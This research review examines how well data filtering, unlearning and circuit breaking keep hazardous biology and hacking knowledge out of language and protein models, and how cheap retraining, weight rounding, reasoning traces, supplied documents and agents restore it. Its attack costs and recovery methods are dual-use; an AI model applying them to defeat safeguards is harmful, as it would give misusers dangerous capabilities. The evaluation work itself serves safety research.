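O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles what it was before. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as circuit breaking and a related method. They report that an attacker can consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred retraining steps. But no defence they tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents.

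Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining a filtered model for 10,000 steps costs about $50 at current prices. They present this as roughly the price of reversing the safeguard, which is slightly overstated because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up by the end of the run. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a language model. For dangerous subjects, finding the text may be harder than the retraining itself.

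### Retraining protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, provide the clearest comparison by size. All their protein models had the same amount of pretraining, so measuring retraining in tokens or as a share of pretraining gives the same comparison between models.

After training models on data with viral proteins filtered out, the researchers retrained them on those proteins for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered at the first test where it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They tested most models only every 500 steps, so the results are ranges. The table shows how much retraining the most strictly filtered models needed to recover their ability to predict a group of viral proteins, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The token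 counts are calculated from the paper's figures for total computation and computation per token.

| Parameters | Retraining tokens | Share of pretraining | Computation (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | up to 130 million | up to 0.04% | below 0.04 |
| 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% | 14–24 |

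Larger models needed more tokens to recover than smaller ones, although Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer. The larger models improved more per step, but not by enough to make up for the larger gap that filtering had created.

The computation needed to restore removed knowledge rises clearly with model size throughout the table. The number of tokens needed rises clearly only up to 650 million parameters, because the ranges for the two largest models overlap. The 3-billion-parameter model needs about four times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model, and this alone could explain why restoring its knowledge took more computation.

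Maiwald and colleagues note that their share rises with model size, while Rathi and Radford's falls. Much of the disagreement may come from the amount of pretraining, which Rathi and Radford increased with model size and Maiwald and colleagues held fixed. If Rathi and Radford had also held it fixed, their share might have fallen more slowly or even risen.

The models needed much less text to regain their ability to predict the effects of mutations than to regain their ability to predict sequences. The 650-million-parameter model needed between 130 and 260 million tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 260 and 390 million. A developer who measured only sequence prediction would therefore overestimate how much retraining it takes to restore the more useful ability after filtering.

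Even the most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, cost less than $80 in rented computing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the computing cost alone seems unlikely to be one. If retraining used the same number of tokens, recovery would cost about $8,000 for a model a hundred times larger, which many people could afford. The number of tokens would also have to rise steeply for the price to deter a well-funded group.

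Some of the lost ability returned without any viral data. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so filtering still lowered performance.

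Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is effective and selective but is not a robust safeguard by itself. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance. Their scores also measure how well the models predict viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### Genome models

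Developers use the same safeguard for models that read DNA. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Pannu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of filtering withstands retraining on the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues report that retraining improved some of the excluded abilities, but point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the lost ability retraining restored.

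*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for genome models trained on filtered data. The tests measure how well a model predicts sequences and the effects of mutations, among other abilities, and the paper focuses especially on attackers who retrain the model. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the work in a Princeton blog post, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

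"Persist" means something different here than in unlearning. A properly filtered model was never trained on the excluded genomes, so any useful information in its hidden layers must have come from related genomes or from data that the filter missed. Such information is closer to the traces discussed earlier than to knowledge that an unlearning method failed to erase. With either method, a tester who looks only at the model's answers may underestimate what it can do after a little retraining.

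### One unlearning method on several models

To compare generations of models, researchers need to apply the same unlearning method and the same relearning test to each. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) come close to this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied twelve unlearning methods to four open-weight models, then retrained the resulting models with a fixed budget. The table shows RMU's results on WMDP, averaged over the biology and hacking questions, where guessing would score 25%.

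| Model | Before unlearning | After RMU | After relearning | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.9% | 32.6% | 50.7% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | 54.6% | 26.5% | 54.2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.8% | 71.9% | 72.0% | no loss to restore |

The two Llama models are the closest pair. The larger one regained 27 percentage points and the smaller one 18, in both cases almost everything the model had lost. The larger model regained more because it had lost more, so the difference isn't evidence that it is more vulnerable. The test can't show which model would have recovered with less retraining, because the amount used was enough for nearly complete recovery in both.

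Model sizes are easier to compare when relearning restores only part of the lost knowledge. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) trains a model to treat text from the forget domain as an unwanted answer. Relearning restored 91% of what NPO had removed from the smaller Llama model and 95% from the larger one. For a variant called SimNPO, the figures were 80% and 95%. These differences are consistent with easier recovery in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

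A small recovery can also mean that the removal method ruined the model instead of removing one subject. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B regained nothing through relearning, but its score on general questions had already fallen from 66% to 27%, close to guessing.

RMU and nine other methods removed no measurable knowledge from Qwen3-32B. The training settings probably made the updates too weak for this model, since even gradient ascent, which ruined Llama-3.1-8B, left it intact. A less likely explanation is that larger or newer models are harder to change.

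The four models also come from three families and differ in size, pretraining data, architecture and post-training. For example, Zephyr is a chat model fine-tuned from another company's base model. If a newer model recovered faster, any of these differences might be responsible. A fair test of the effect of generation would use models of the same size from one family, adjust the unlearning settings for each, and measure how much retraining each needs to recover the same share of the knowledge it lost. Even then, newer models usually have different training data, so the test would show whether recovery changed between releases but not what caused the change.

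*BLADE* (2026) tested models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on a single benchmark of facts about invented authors. The researchers retrained each model once on the material it had unlearned, which weakened the unlearning from both their own method and a competing one. Invented biographies are a poor substitute for a field of science, because a model learns them in a short fine-tuning stage but learns real scientific facts from many documents throughout pretraining.

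### Unlearning methods designed to resist retraining

Xiao and colleagues explain why so many unlearning methods are easy to reverse. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read text from the forget domain, and found that most of the variation lay along a few directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes activity along these directions. This activity is also the easiest to restore, because many texts share these directions, so training on almost any part of the forget domain pushes it back.

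Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses along a direction as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is how much the activity varies along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along the minor one. The theory assumes that the network responds to training in a roughly linear way, so it is a guide to the pattern and not a way of predicting the cost of a real attack.

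Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the calculation that guides unlearning, so the method has to change the minor ones. They tested it with the divided sets of facts described earlier. The original model scored 57.6% on the hacking questions in WMDP. The table compares four methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of some of the network's layers away from their original values, and CIR removes widely shared directions from each update to the weights.

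| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Minor components made almost no difference to RMU on their own. Most of the improvement came from combining MLP Breaking and CIR, and adding minor components reduced the recovered score by another 5.6 points. As a check, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones. The score after relearning was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone, so the choice of directions seems to matter. On the biology questions, the model with the best combination scored 26.4% after relearning, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

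This is a large improvement on RMU, but it was measured against a limited attack. The theory implies that more retraining reverses more of the change, although Xiao and colleagues argue that some minor directions would still be hard to restore. An attacker can also choose a different training algorithm. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed to slow relearning by plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained an image generator with Adam, a more common algorithm, their method was about as vulnerable as existing ones.

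Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and minor components again reduced recovery. The benefit is therefore less likely to depend on one developer's training data or architecture. But all three models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, so the tests can't show whether this kind of unlearning becomes easier or harder to reverse as models grow.

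## Whether better reasoners rederive what was removed

Relearning takes further training, but a model might also rederive a removed fact by reasoning alone. Several research groups have tested unlearned models that write out their reasoning, and supposedly forgotten facts often appear in that reasoning. In most of these cases, the most likely explanation is that unlearning never erased the facts, not that the model rederived them as predicted in the forum argument.

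### Exposure, deduction and guessing

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a harmless example. In their invented family, Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose a developer removes that fact, but the model still knows two others:

- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

A user asks who Wyatt is to Camila, and the model answers "child". This is exposure if the removed fact was still in the weights and the question brought it out. It is deduction if the model combined the two retained facts. It could also be a lucky guess. Wyatt is a man's name, which leaves six of the dataset's 11 family relations, so a guess would be right about one time in six.

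Only deduction counts as rederivation. Even this deduction isn't certain, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't always settle which of these happened. A model that remembers the answer may still cite the two facts in support of it. A better check is to remove one of the supporting facts as well. Let e be the chance that the removed fact survived, d the chance that the model deduces it if it didn't survive, and q the chance of a correct guess if both fail. The model then answers correctly with probability

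1 − (1 − e)(1 − d)(1 − q)

Suppose q is one sixth and the model answers correctly 60% of the time. Removing a supporting fact makes deduction impossible, and accuracy falls to 30%. Then e is 16% and d is 43%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that removing the fact does no other damage. None of the studies below separates the three explanations this way.

### Forgotten facts in written reasoning

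Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two DeepSeek reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the models' written reasoning, or "trace", for leaks. A trace counted as leaking if it added relevant facts or inferences, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer. The last two rows of the table show averages across three mathematics and science tests.

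| | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before unlearning | 61.8% | 75.7% |
| Correct answers after RMU | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| Leaking traces before unlearning | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Leaking traces after RMU | 19.7% | 31.2% |
| Reasoning score before unlearning | 52.7% | 65.7% |
| Reasoning score after RMU | 49.5% | 48.9% |

RMU worked equally well on both models when judged by answers alone. The larger model leaked the removed knowledge in more of its reasoning traces, as expected if better reasoners rederive more. But RMU had damaged the larger model's reasoning so much that it no longer scored higher than the smaller model on reasoning. It still had far more general knowledge, scoring 68% on a broad test of academic subjects compared with the smaller model's 46%. Greater knowledge therefore explains the extra leaks at least as well as better reasoning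 does.

The definition of a leak also combines exposure with deduction. A trace counts as leaking whether the model recalls the forgotten fact, deduces it, or adds a relevant fact from a textbook. *CiPO* (2026), which presents another unlearning method for reasoning models, has the same problem because its judge gives one score for how much a trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten fact.

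Wang, Fan and colleagues also tried to stop the models from reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. If the models had been working out removed answers, their accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed at about 31% in both models. This is weak evidence against rederivation, because accuracy was already near chance and the models didn't reliably stop reasoning. Between 19% and 27% of responses still leaked.

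Their own method, R²MU, applies RMU to the model's reasoning about forget-domain text as well as to the text itself. To protect general reasoning, training also keeps the model's activations steady on worked mathematics problems. Without these problems, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. With them, reasoning scores stayed close to their original levels, and the share of reasoning traces that leaked forget-domain knowledge fell to 1% in the smaller model and zero in the larger one.

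*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found a serious side effect of R²MU. Maccoby and Wang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on biographies of invented authors, then used R²MU to remove what it had learned about some of them. On at least 95% of questions about those authors, the model's reasoning collapsed into repetitive or incoherent text. The model could still score well on mathematics, because the collapse occurred on the removed subject. But a reasoning trace may leak nothing only because it is illegible.

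Invented authors make it easier to recognise exposure. After unlearning with a method other than R²MU, a model's reasoning described an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, as Ethiopian and named one of her books. The model could have guessed her nationality from her name, but it could hardly have guessed or deduced the title, *The Hidden Truth of the Leaky Gut*, so that information must have survived in the weights. A test built on arbitrary facts like these can't show much about rederivation, because a model can hardly deduce them.

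REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's alternative, leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts off the rest of the reasoning and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. None of the final answers leaked. On a scale where 1 means the reasoning contains nothing from the forget set, REDaCT scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while four ordinary unlearning methods scored between 0.16 and 0.77.

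REDaCT filters the model's output, so it isn't knowledge removal as defined here, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. When Maccoby and Wang tested it on 400 questions about the forgotten authors, the classifier found a leak in every initial trace. REDaCT also prevented leaks in answers to indirect questions, each of which drew on about three of the original ones. But Maccoby and Wang warn that it may miss a leak spread over several sentences, and a deduction would often be spread out that way.

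Writing out reasoning can also help a model remember. In *ShadowBench* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn Elon Musk. It soon stopped reproducing the text it was meant to forget, but still named him in its reasoning when it solved the test questions. The researchers also took 50 questions that Qwen3, an open-weight model, had answered correctly after reasoning, and repeated them with an instruction not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Some of this drop may be an artefact of choosing only questions that the model had got right the first time. But if naming the subject does help a model retrieve facts about it, longer reasoning could improve recall as well as deduction. A model that recovers more when it reasons for longer is therefore not necessarily rederiving anything.

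### Removing the facts that support a deduction

To keep a model from deducing a removed fact, a developer also has to remove some of the facts it can be deduced from. Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning. They fine-tuned four models on 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relation from others. They tried to remove 55 of the relations, one at a time.

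Removing only the target fact was easy. Making it impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten facts, and no method could remove 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% of the others. The larger models did somewhat better. When gradient ascent removed at least 80% of the necessary facts, the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept 77% and 72% of the other facts, compared with 66% and 62% for two models with about 1.5 billion. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, which helps unlearning remove the related facts too.

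Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied the same problem in two much newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may leave in place the facts that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Either parent provides a path back to the removed fact, so a developer has to break both paths. The researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, which had about 28 paths each in Gemma and 32 in Qwen.

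Their score runs from about 0, when the supporting paths are as strong as before, to 1, when every path is broken. A path counts as no stronger than its weakest fact. The table shows the results for NPO combined with training on facts to retain. "Nearby answers unchanged" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered as before.

| Facts removed | Gemma: paths weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen: paths weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged |
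|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Target and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

A minimum cut is the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every path the search found. Removing only this set preserved much more neighbouring knowledge than removing all the supporting facts, but in Gemma it left many paths usable. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search found fewer of the paths to the additional targets.

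If a better reasoner can follow longer chains of facts, it has more ways to derive each removed fact, and blocking them seems to require removing more useful knowledge. Both studies checked whether the supporting facts were still in the model, but neither measured how often the model used them to derive what was removed. A model may hold two facts without ever combining them.

### Indirect questions and model strength

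In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models indirect questions. For example, after removing the fact that a man named Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. To deduce the answer, Europe, the model would need the removed fact, so a correct answer may mean that the model never forgot it. The model could also guess Europe from the name.

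Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, with six types of indirect question. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that each method removed, so a lower number means more of that accuracy survived. The figures for indirect questions are averages over the six types, calculated from the published scores. Task Vector subtracts the change in weights that extra training on the forget data would cause. PALU makes the model less certain of its next word at the start of sensitive passages, and Attention-Shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget data.

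| Method | 8B direct | 8B indirect | 14B direct | 14B indirect | 32B direct | 32B indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 71 | 29 | 37 | 18 | 28 |
| NPO | 72 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 59 | 49 |
| Task Vector | 59 | 48 | 61 | 52 | 69 | 59 |
| PALU | 21 | 39 | 80 | 63 | 62 | 31 |
| RMU | 22 | 50 | 18 | 21 | 51 | 39 |
| Attention-Shifting | 6 | 15 | 57 | 50 | 16 | 24 |
| Average | 42 | 45 | 46 | 42 | 46 | 38 |

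On average, unlearning removes less of the ability to answer indirect questions as models grow, while its effect on direct questions stays about the same. This is consistent with the forum argument, but the individual methods don't support a trend. From the smallest model to the largest, indirect questions became easier relative to direct ones for PALU, RMU and Attention-Shifting, and harder for the other three methods. The smallest model is a Llama and the other two are Qwen models, and the researchers tuned each method separately for each model. None of the comparisons varied how long a model reasoned.

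Some question types are also poor tests of memory. One requires the model to eliminate alternatives, which makes guessing easier. Another requires it to reason backwards from something that didn't happen. In one published example, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X doesn't, so the model can conclude from the question alone that X isn't his student. Gradient ascent removed 89% of the smallest model's accuracy on this second type, which may reflect damage to its reasoning more than forgetting.

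The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten answers. In one test, they asked each question five times with some randomness and counted a success if any answer was right, so lucky guesses can count as recovered answers. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of five independent guesses is right 67% of the time.

Another of their tests gives much clearer evidence of exposure. They stored the weights at lower precision, rounding each to one of a few possible values. In models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, this restored between 78% and 89% of the forgotten answers. Rounding can't supply facts, and there is no reason to expect it to improve reasoning, so most of what these models seemed to have forgotten was still there. Unlearning had probably moved the weights so little that rounding cancelled the change.

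### Inference from scattered hints

*Connecting the Dots* provides stronger evidence of inference. In its city experiment, GPT-3.5 identified Paris from its distances to other cities. No single training document contained the answer, so exposure can't explain the result, and the researchers compared the results with a baseline for guessing. In another task, the model learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips.

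However, *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the inference happens during training, not when the model answers. When the researchers put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on three of them, including the cities and the coins. They didn't test whether it would do better if it could write out its reasoning, and left that for later work. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in these experiments therefore shows that it learned more from scattered evidence, but not what it could have worked out by thinking for longer.

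The model also already knew about Paris and only had to work out which city an unfamiliar label referred to. That is easier than reconstructing knowledge of a city it had never read about, which is what a filtered model usually has to do.

Later research has mostly studied other questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces this line of work to a 2023 experiment in which a model was trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, speaks German, and answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. In a 2025 experiment, models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risky. Both experiments concern a model's own behaviour, not removed knowledge.

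*Out-of-Context Abduction* is closer to the question. It found the ability in GPT-4o but not in GPT-4o mini. It also found that prior knowledge of a description of a chatbot's personality made it easier to train the model to behave as described. If this holds more widely, facts that a filter leaves in place might speed up relearning even when the model can't deduce anything from them. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these experiments tested 2026 reasoning models.

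### How much of this is rederivation

Unlearned models probably rederived little of the knowledge that researchers have recovered from them. The invented biographies and the rounding test point clearly to exposure. Some correct answers to indirect questions may be real deductions, but the published scores don't show how many. The best evidence of rederivation comes from models that never had the knowledge, such as Marosi and Antal's chess models, which partly learned how to respond to a check without seeing one.

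The deductions in these tests are also short. *GONE* (2026), another unlearning benchmark, uses chains of two or three facts, and the questions from Qian and colleagues are similar. None of the studies tests a long derivation, in which a model has to find the useful facts itself and reason correctly for dozens of steps. Success on short chains is weak evidence of success on long ones, because errors compound with every step.

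No study here compares removal across levels of reasoning ability while keeping the model's knowledge the same. The studies that test several models use ones that also differ in size, and usually in family and training data. Wang, Fan and colleagues came closest by using an empty reasoning section to try to make the same models reason less, but the models kept reasoning anyway. We therefore don't yet know whether better reasoners rederive more of what a developer removed.

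These results count against unlearning much more than against data filtering, because a well-filtered model has little suppressed knowledge for its reasoning to expose.

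## Supplied documents and tools, compared across model strength

A document can give a filtered model facts that it can neither recall nor deduce. A stronger model might use the same document better and so close more of the gap that removal left. A direct test would compare filtered and unfiltered models at two or more levels of strength, all with the same documents or tools. Nobody seems to have published such a test. O'Brien and colleagues gave documents to filtered models of a single size, and the studies that compare many models use unfiltered ones.

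### Restoring knowledge through the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues use the word "ununlearning" for putting removed knowledge back through the prompt. They count whatever is in the prompt, and whatever the model can retrieve, as part of its knowledge, along with what its weights store. Removal changes only the weights. If M is the original model, M′ the same model after removal and x a question about the removed subject, they argue that an adversary can write a prompt for which

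M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

Since even exact unlearning can't prevent this, they conclude that developers would also have to keep checking prompts and answers for attempts to bring the knowledge back. They doubt that such checks can catch every attempt, because whether a question is harmful often depends on its context. Malicious users can even learn from refusals which requests were on the right track.

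This is a good argument that removal can't be the only safeguard. It doesn't show how much a user gains, since someone who can write out the removed knowledge already has it. Shumailov and colleagues made no measurements, and they acknowledge that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description. How closely the two sides of the formula match has to be tested, and could depend on the model's strength.

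### What an abstract restored

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked it for questions that experts could answer from memory, that non-experts would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly matched the unfiltered model with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining difference arose because the unfiltered model could combine the abstracts with knowledge from its training.

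The abstracts therefore closed most of the gap, but the test was designed to make that easy. Each prompt contained the right passage and no misleading or conflicting text. Models with 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training could already use that passage, so a stronger model has little room to do better.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made a large difference, because it also disrupts how the network processes text in the prompt. The combined models tended not to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also withstood prompts with 16 solved example questions, an attack on which filtering alone did worse than circuit breaking alone.

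However, circuit breaking quickly became ineffective when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. No defence held when they retrained the models on biology papers and also supplied the abstracts.

A company that keeps its weights private can prevent the retraining half of this attack. O'Brien and colleagues even see a filtered model's ability to use documents as an advantage for such companies. The company could connect the model to a database of the removed knowledge only for trusted users, such as vetted researchers.

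### Unfamiliar documents and stronger models

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten leading models learn from documents on subjects they don't know. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered some real material, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Each model was therefore in much the same position as a well-filtered one, with broad general knowledge but little knowledge of the test's subject. But no model already knew the material, so we can't tell from the scores what share of the knowledge gap the documents closed.

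The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, but two other models agreed with more than 90% of its judgements. The scores are low partly because an answer had to meet all of a task's requirements, which averaged 16.6 per task. O'Brien and colleagues asked for one fact from one paragraph, while a typical CL-bench task requires the model to learn a set of rules and apply all of them.

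Stronger models did better, but not by much. The weakest of the ten, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 13.2%. Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*, a page that collects published scores, lists 10.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has only about nine billion parameters. A method designed to improve that model's use of documents raised its score to 15.8%, the same score that Dou and colleagues report for Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than its predecessor, because it often failed to follow chains of reasoning in long documents and broke rules stated in them.

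Comparing GPT-5.1 at low and high reasoning effort best isolates the effect of reasoning. Higher effort helped it learn from documents only slightly, raising the share of tasks it solved from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from higher effort in several categories and did worse in others.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. Stronger models' failed answers were less likely to ignore something in the documents, with 55% doing so for GPT-5.1 and 66% for Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models. But for every model, between 60% and 66% of failed answers misapplied what the documents said, with no clear relation to strength. Because stronger models fail less often, misapplication still falls as a share of all answers, from about 55% for Doubao 1.6 to 47% for GPT-5.1.

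The type of document mattered at least as much as the model. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying provisions of legal or regulatory text, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. On tasks where the models had to work out the rules from experimental data or a simulation, the average was 11.8%. A document that states the missing knowledge is therefore likely to restore much more of it than one that contains only the evidence for it.

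CL-bench probably understates how useful a document would be to someone misusing a model. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained formatting errors, which such a person could often ignore. On the other hand, each set of documents contained everything the model needed, and a real user may not have a complete set. Some of the documents also contradicted what the models had learned in training. A filtered model would have less to override in its forget domain, but also less background for understanding what it reads.

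Models showed similar limits in later tests. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that leading models still solve less than 24% of CL-bench. They tried twelve ways of helping a model search the documents, reflect on its answer or check it, and found little improvement over putting all the documents in the prompt. On CL-bench Life, a related test with messy everyday material such as group conversations, GPT-5.5 scored highest of twelve models, at 22.2%, according to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*. These results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

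### From chatbots to agents

The earlier argument, that an attacker could run the same search without the model, comes from a footnote in O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 paper. Their 2026 conference version doesn't include the footnote.

The footnote's claim holds for a chatbot that only repeats what it finds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person who has the right document succeeds at a task 10% of the time. A chatbot that reads the document back adds nothing. An agent that plans the work, combines several sources, tests the result and corrects its mistakes might raise the chance to 35% with its knowledge filtered, or 40% without filtering. The filtered agent then adds 25 percentage points, and filtering prevents only another five. The agent helps mainly through the work it does after finding the document, and filtering leaves its ability to do that work largely intact.

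The evidence that newer models are more capable as agents is better. Letta's *Context-Bench*, a ranking last updated in February 2026, scores agents on finding and reasoning about information in data files. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77%, compared with 59% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 scored 83%, compared with 53.5% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 80%, compared with 72% for the larger and more expensive Gemini 3 Pro.

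Three models appear in both tests, though with somewhat different settings:

| | CL-bench | Context-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 72% |

Of the three, Opus 4.5 was the best at learning unfamiliar material and the worst at finding and reasoning about information in files. An attacker who uses a filtered agent needs both abilities, so neither score alone shows how much of the gap the agent would close.

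The software around a model matters too. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists six agent designs built on GPT-5-mini, which solved between 12% and 26% of the tasks. Every score is a multiple of two, which suggests the test has perhaps only 50 tasks, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The best design met 63% of the individual requirements. If it had met each one independently, it would have completed a typical task less than 0.1% of the time, far below its actual 26%. Tasks with few requirements explain some of the gap, but the agent's errors must also be strongly correlated. In the simple model of refilling described earlier, correlated errors make protection weaken gradually as ability grows, instead of holding for years and then collapsing.

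Agents can also learn without documents, by trial and error. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, gives a model unfamiliar games without the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 won the first level of some games with a mistaken or incomplete idea of the rules, then built on the mistake in the next level. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the prompt.

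This improvement is far larger than any in the document tests, which suggests that stronger agents may recover missing knowledge much better when they can experiment. But unlike most laboratory work, a game gives immediate feedback on every move and allows mistakes.

### Knowledge an agent can't reach or recognise

A search tool can restore only knowledge that the agent can reach and recognises as relevant. *CLBench-V* (2026), a test that combines text with images, finds that models given identical material differ widely in how well they identify the relevant parts and apply them. These abilities don't always improve together. Of the six models tested, a 30-billion-parameter model was best at finding relevant information and learning new knowledge, but a different model was best at applying new information.

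In one CL-bench task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a software manual. The user asked it to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist, and the model correctly refused. But its alternative plan left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance that the manual described. Zhong and colleagues found that such omissions are easy to make. The user's request left out 76.7% of the conditions a good answer had to meet, but 95.5% of the conditions could be traced to the documents. A filtered model may be especially prone to such omissions in its forget domain, where it lacks an expert's sense of what matters.

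Suppose that a missing piece of knowledge is within the agent's reach with probability a, that the agent recognises it as relevant with probability k, and that it then applies it correctly with probability u. If the agent can also deduce the piece without help with probability d, it refills the piece with probability

1 − (1 − d)(1 − a × k × u)

The table shows the chance of refilling all five pieces that an invented task requires, assuming d = 0.2 and independent errors. In the last column, one of the five pieces cannot be refilled.

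| k and u | All five within reach | One out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Better reading helps a lot when all the necessary information is available, but if one piece is missing, even a perfect reader succeeds only 20% of the time because it has to deduce that piece.

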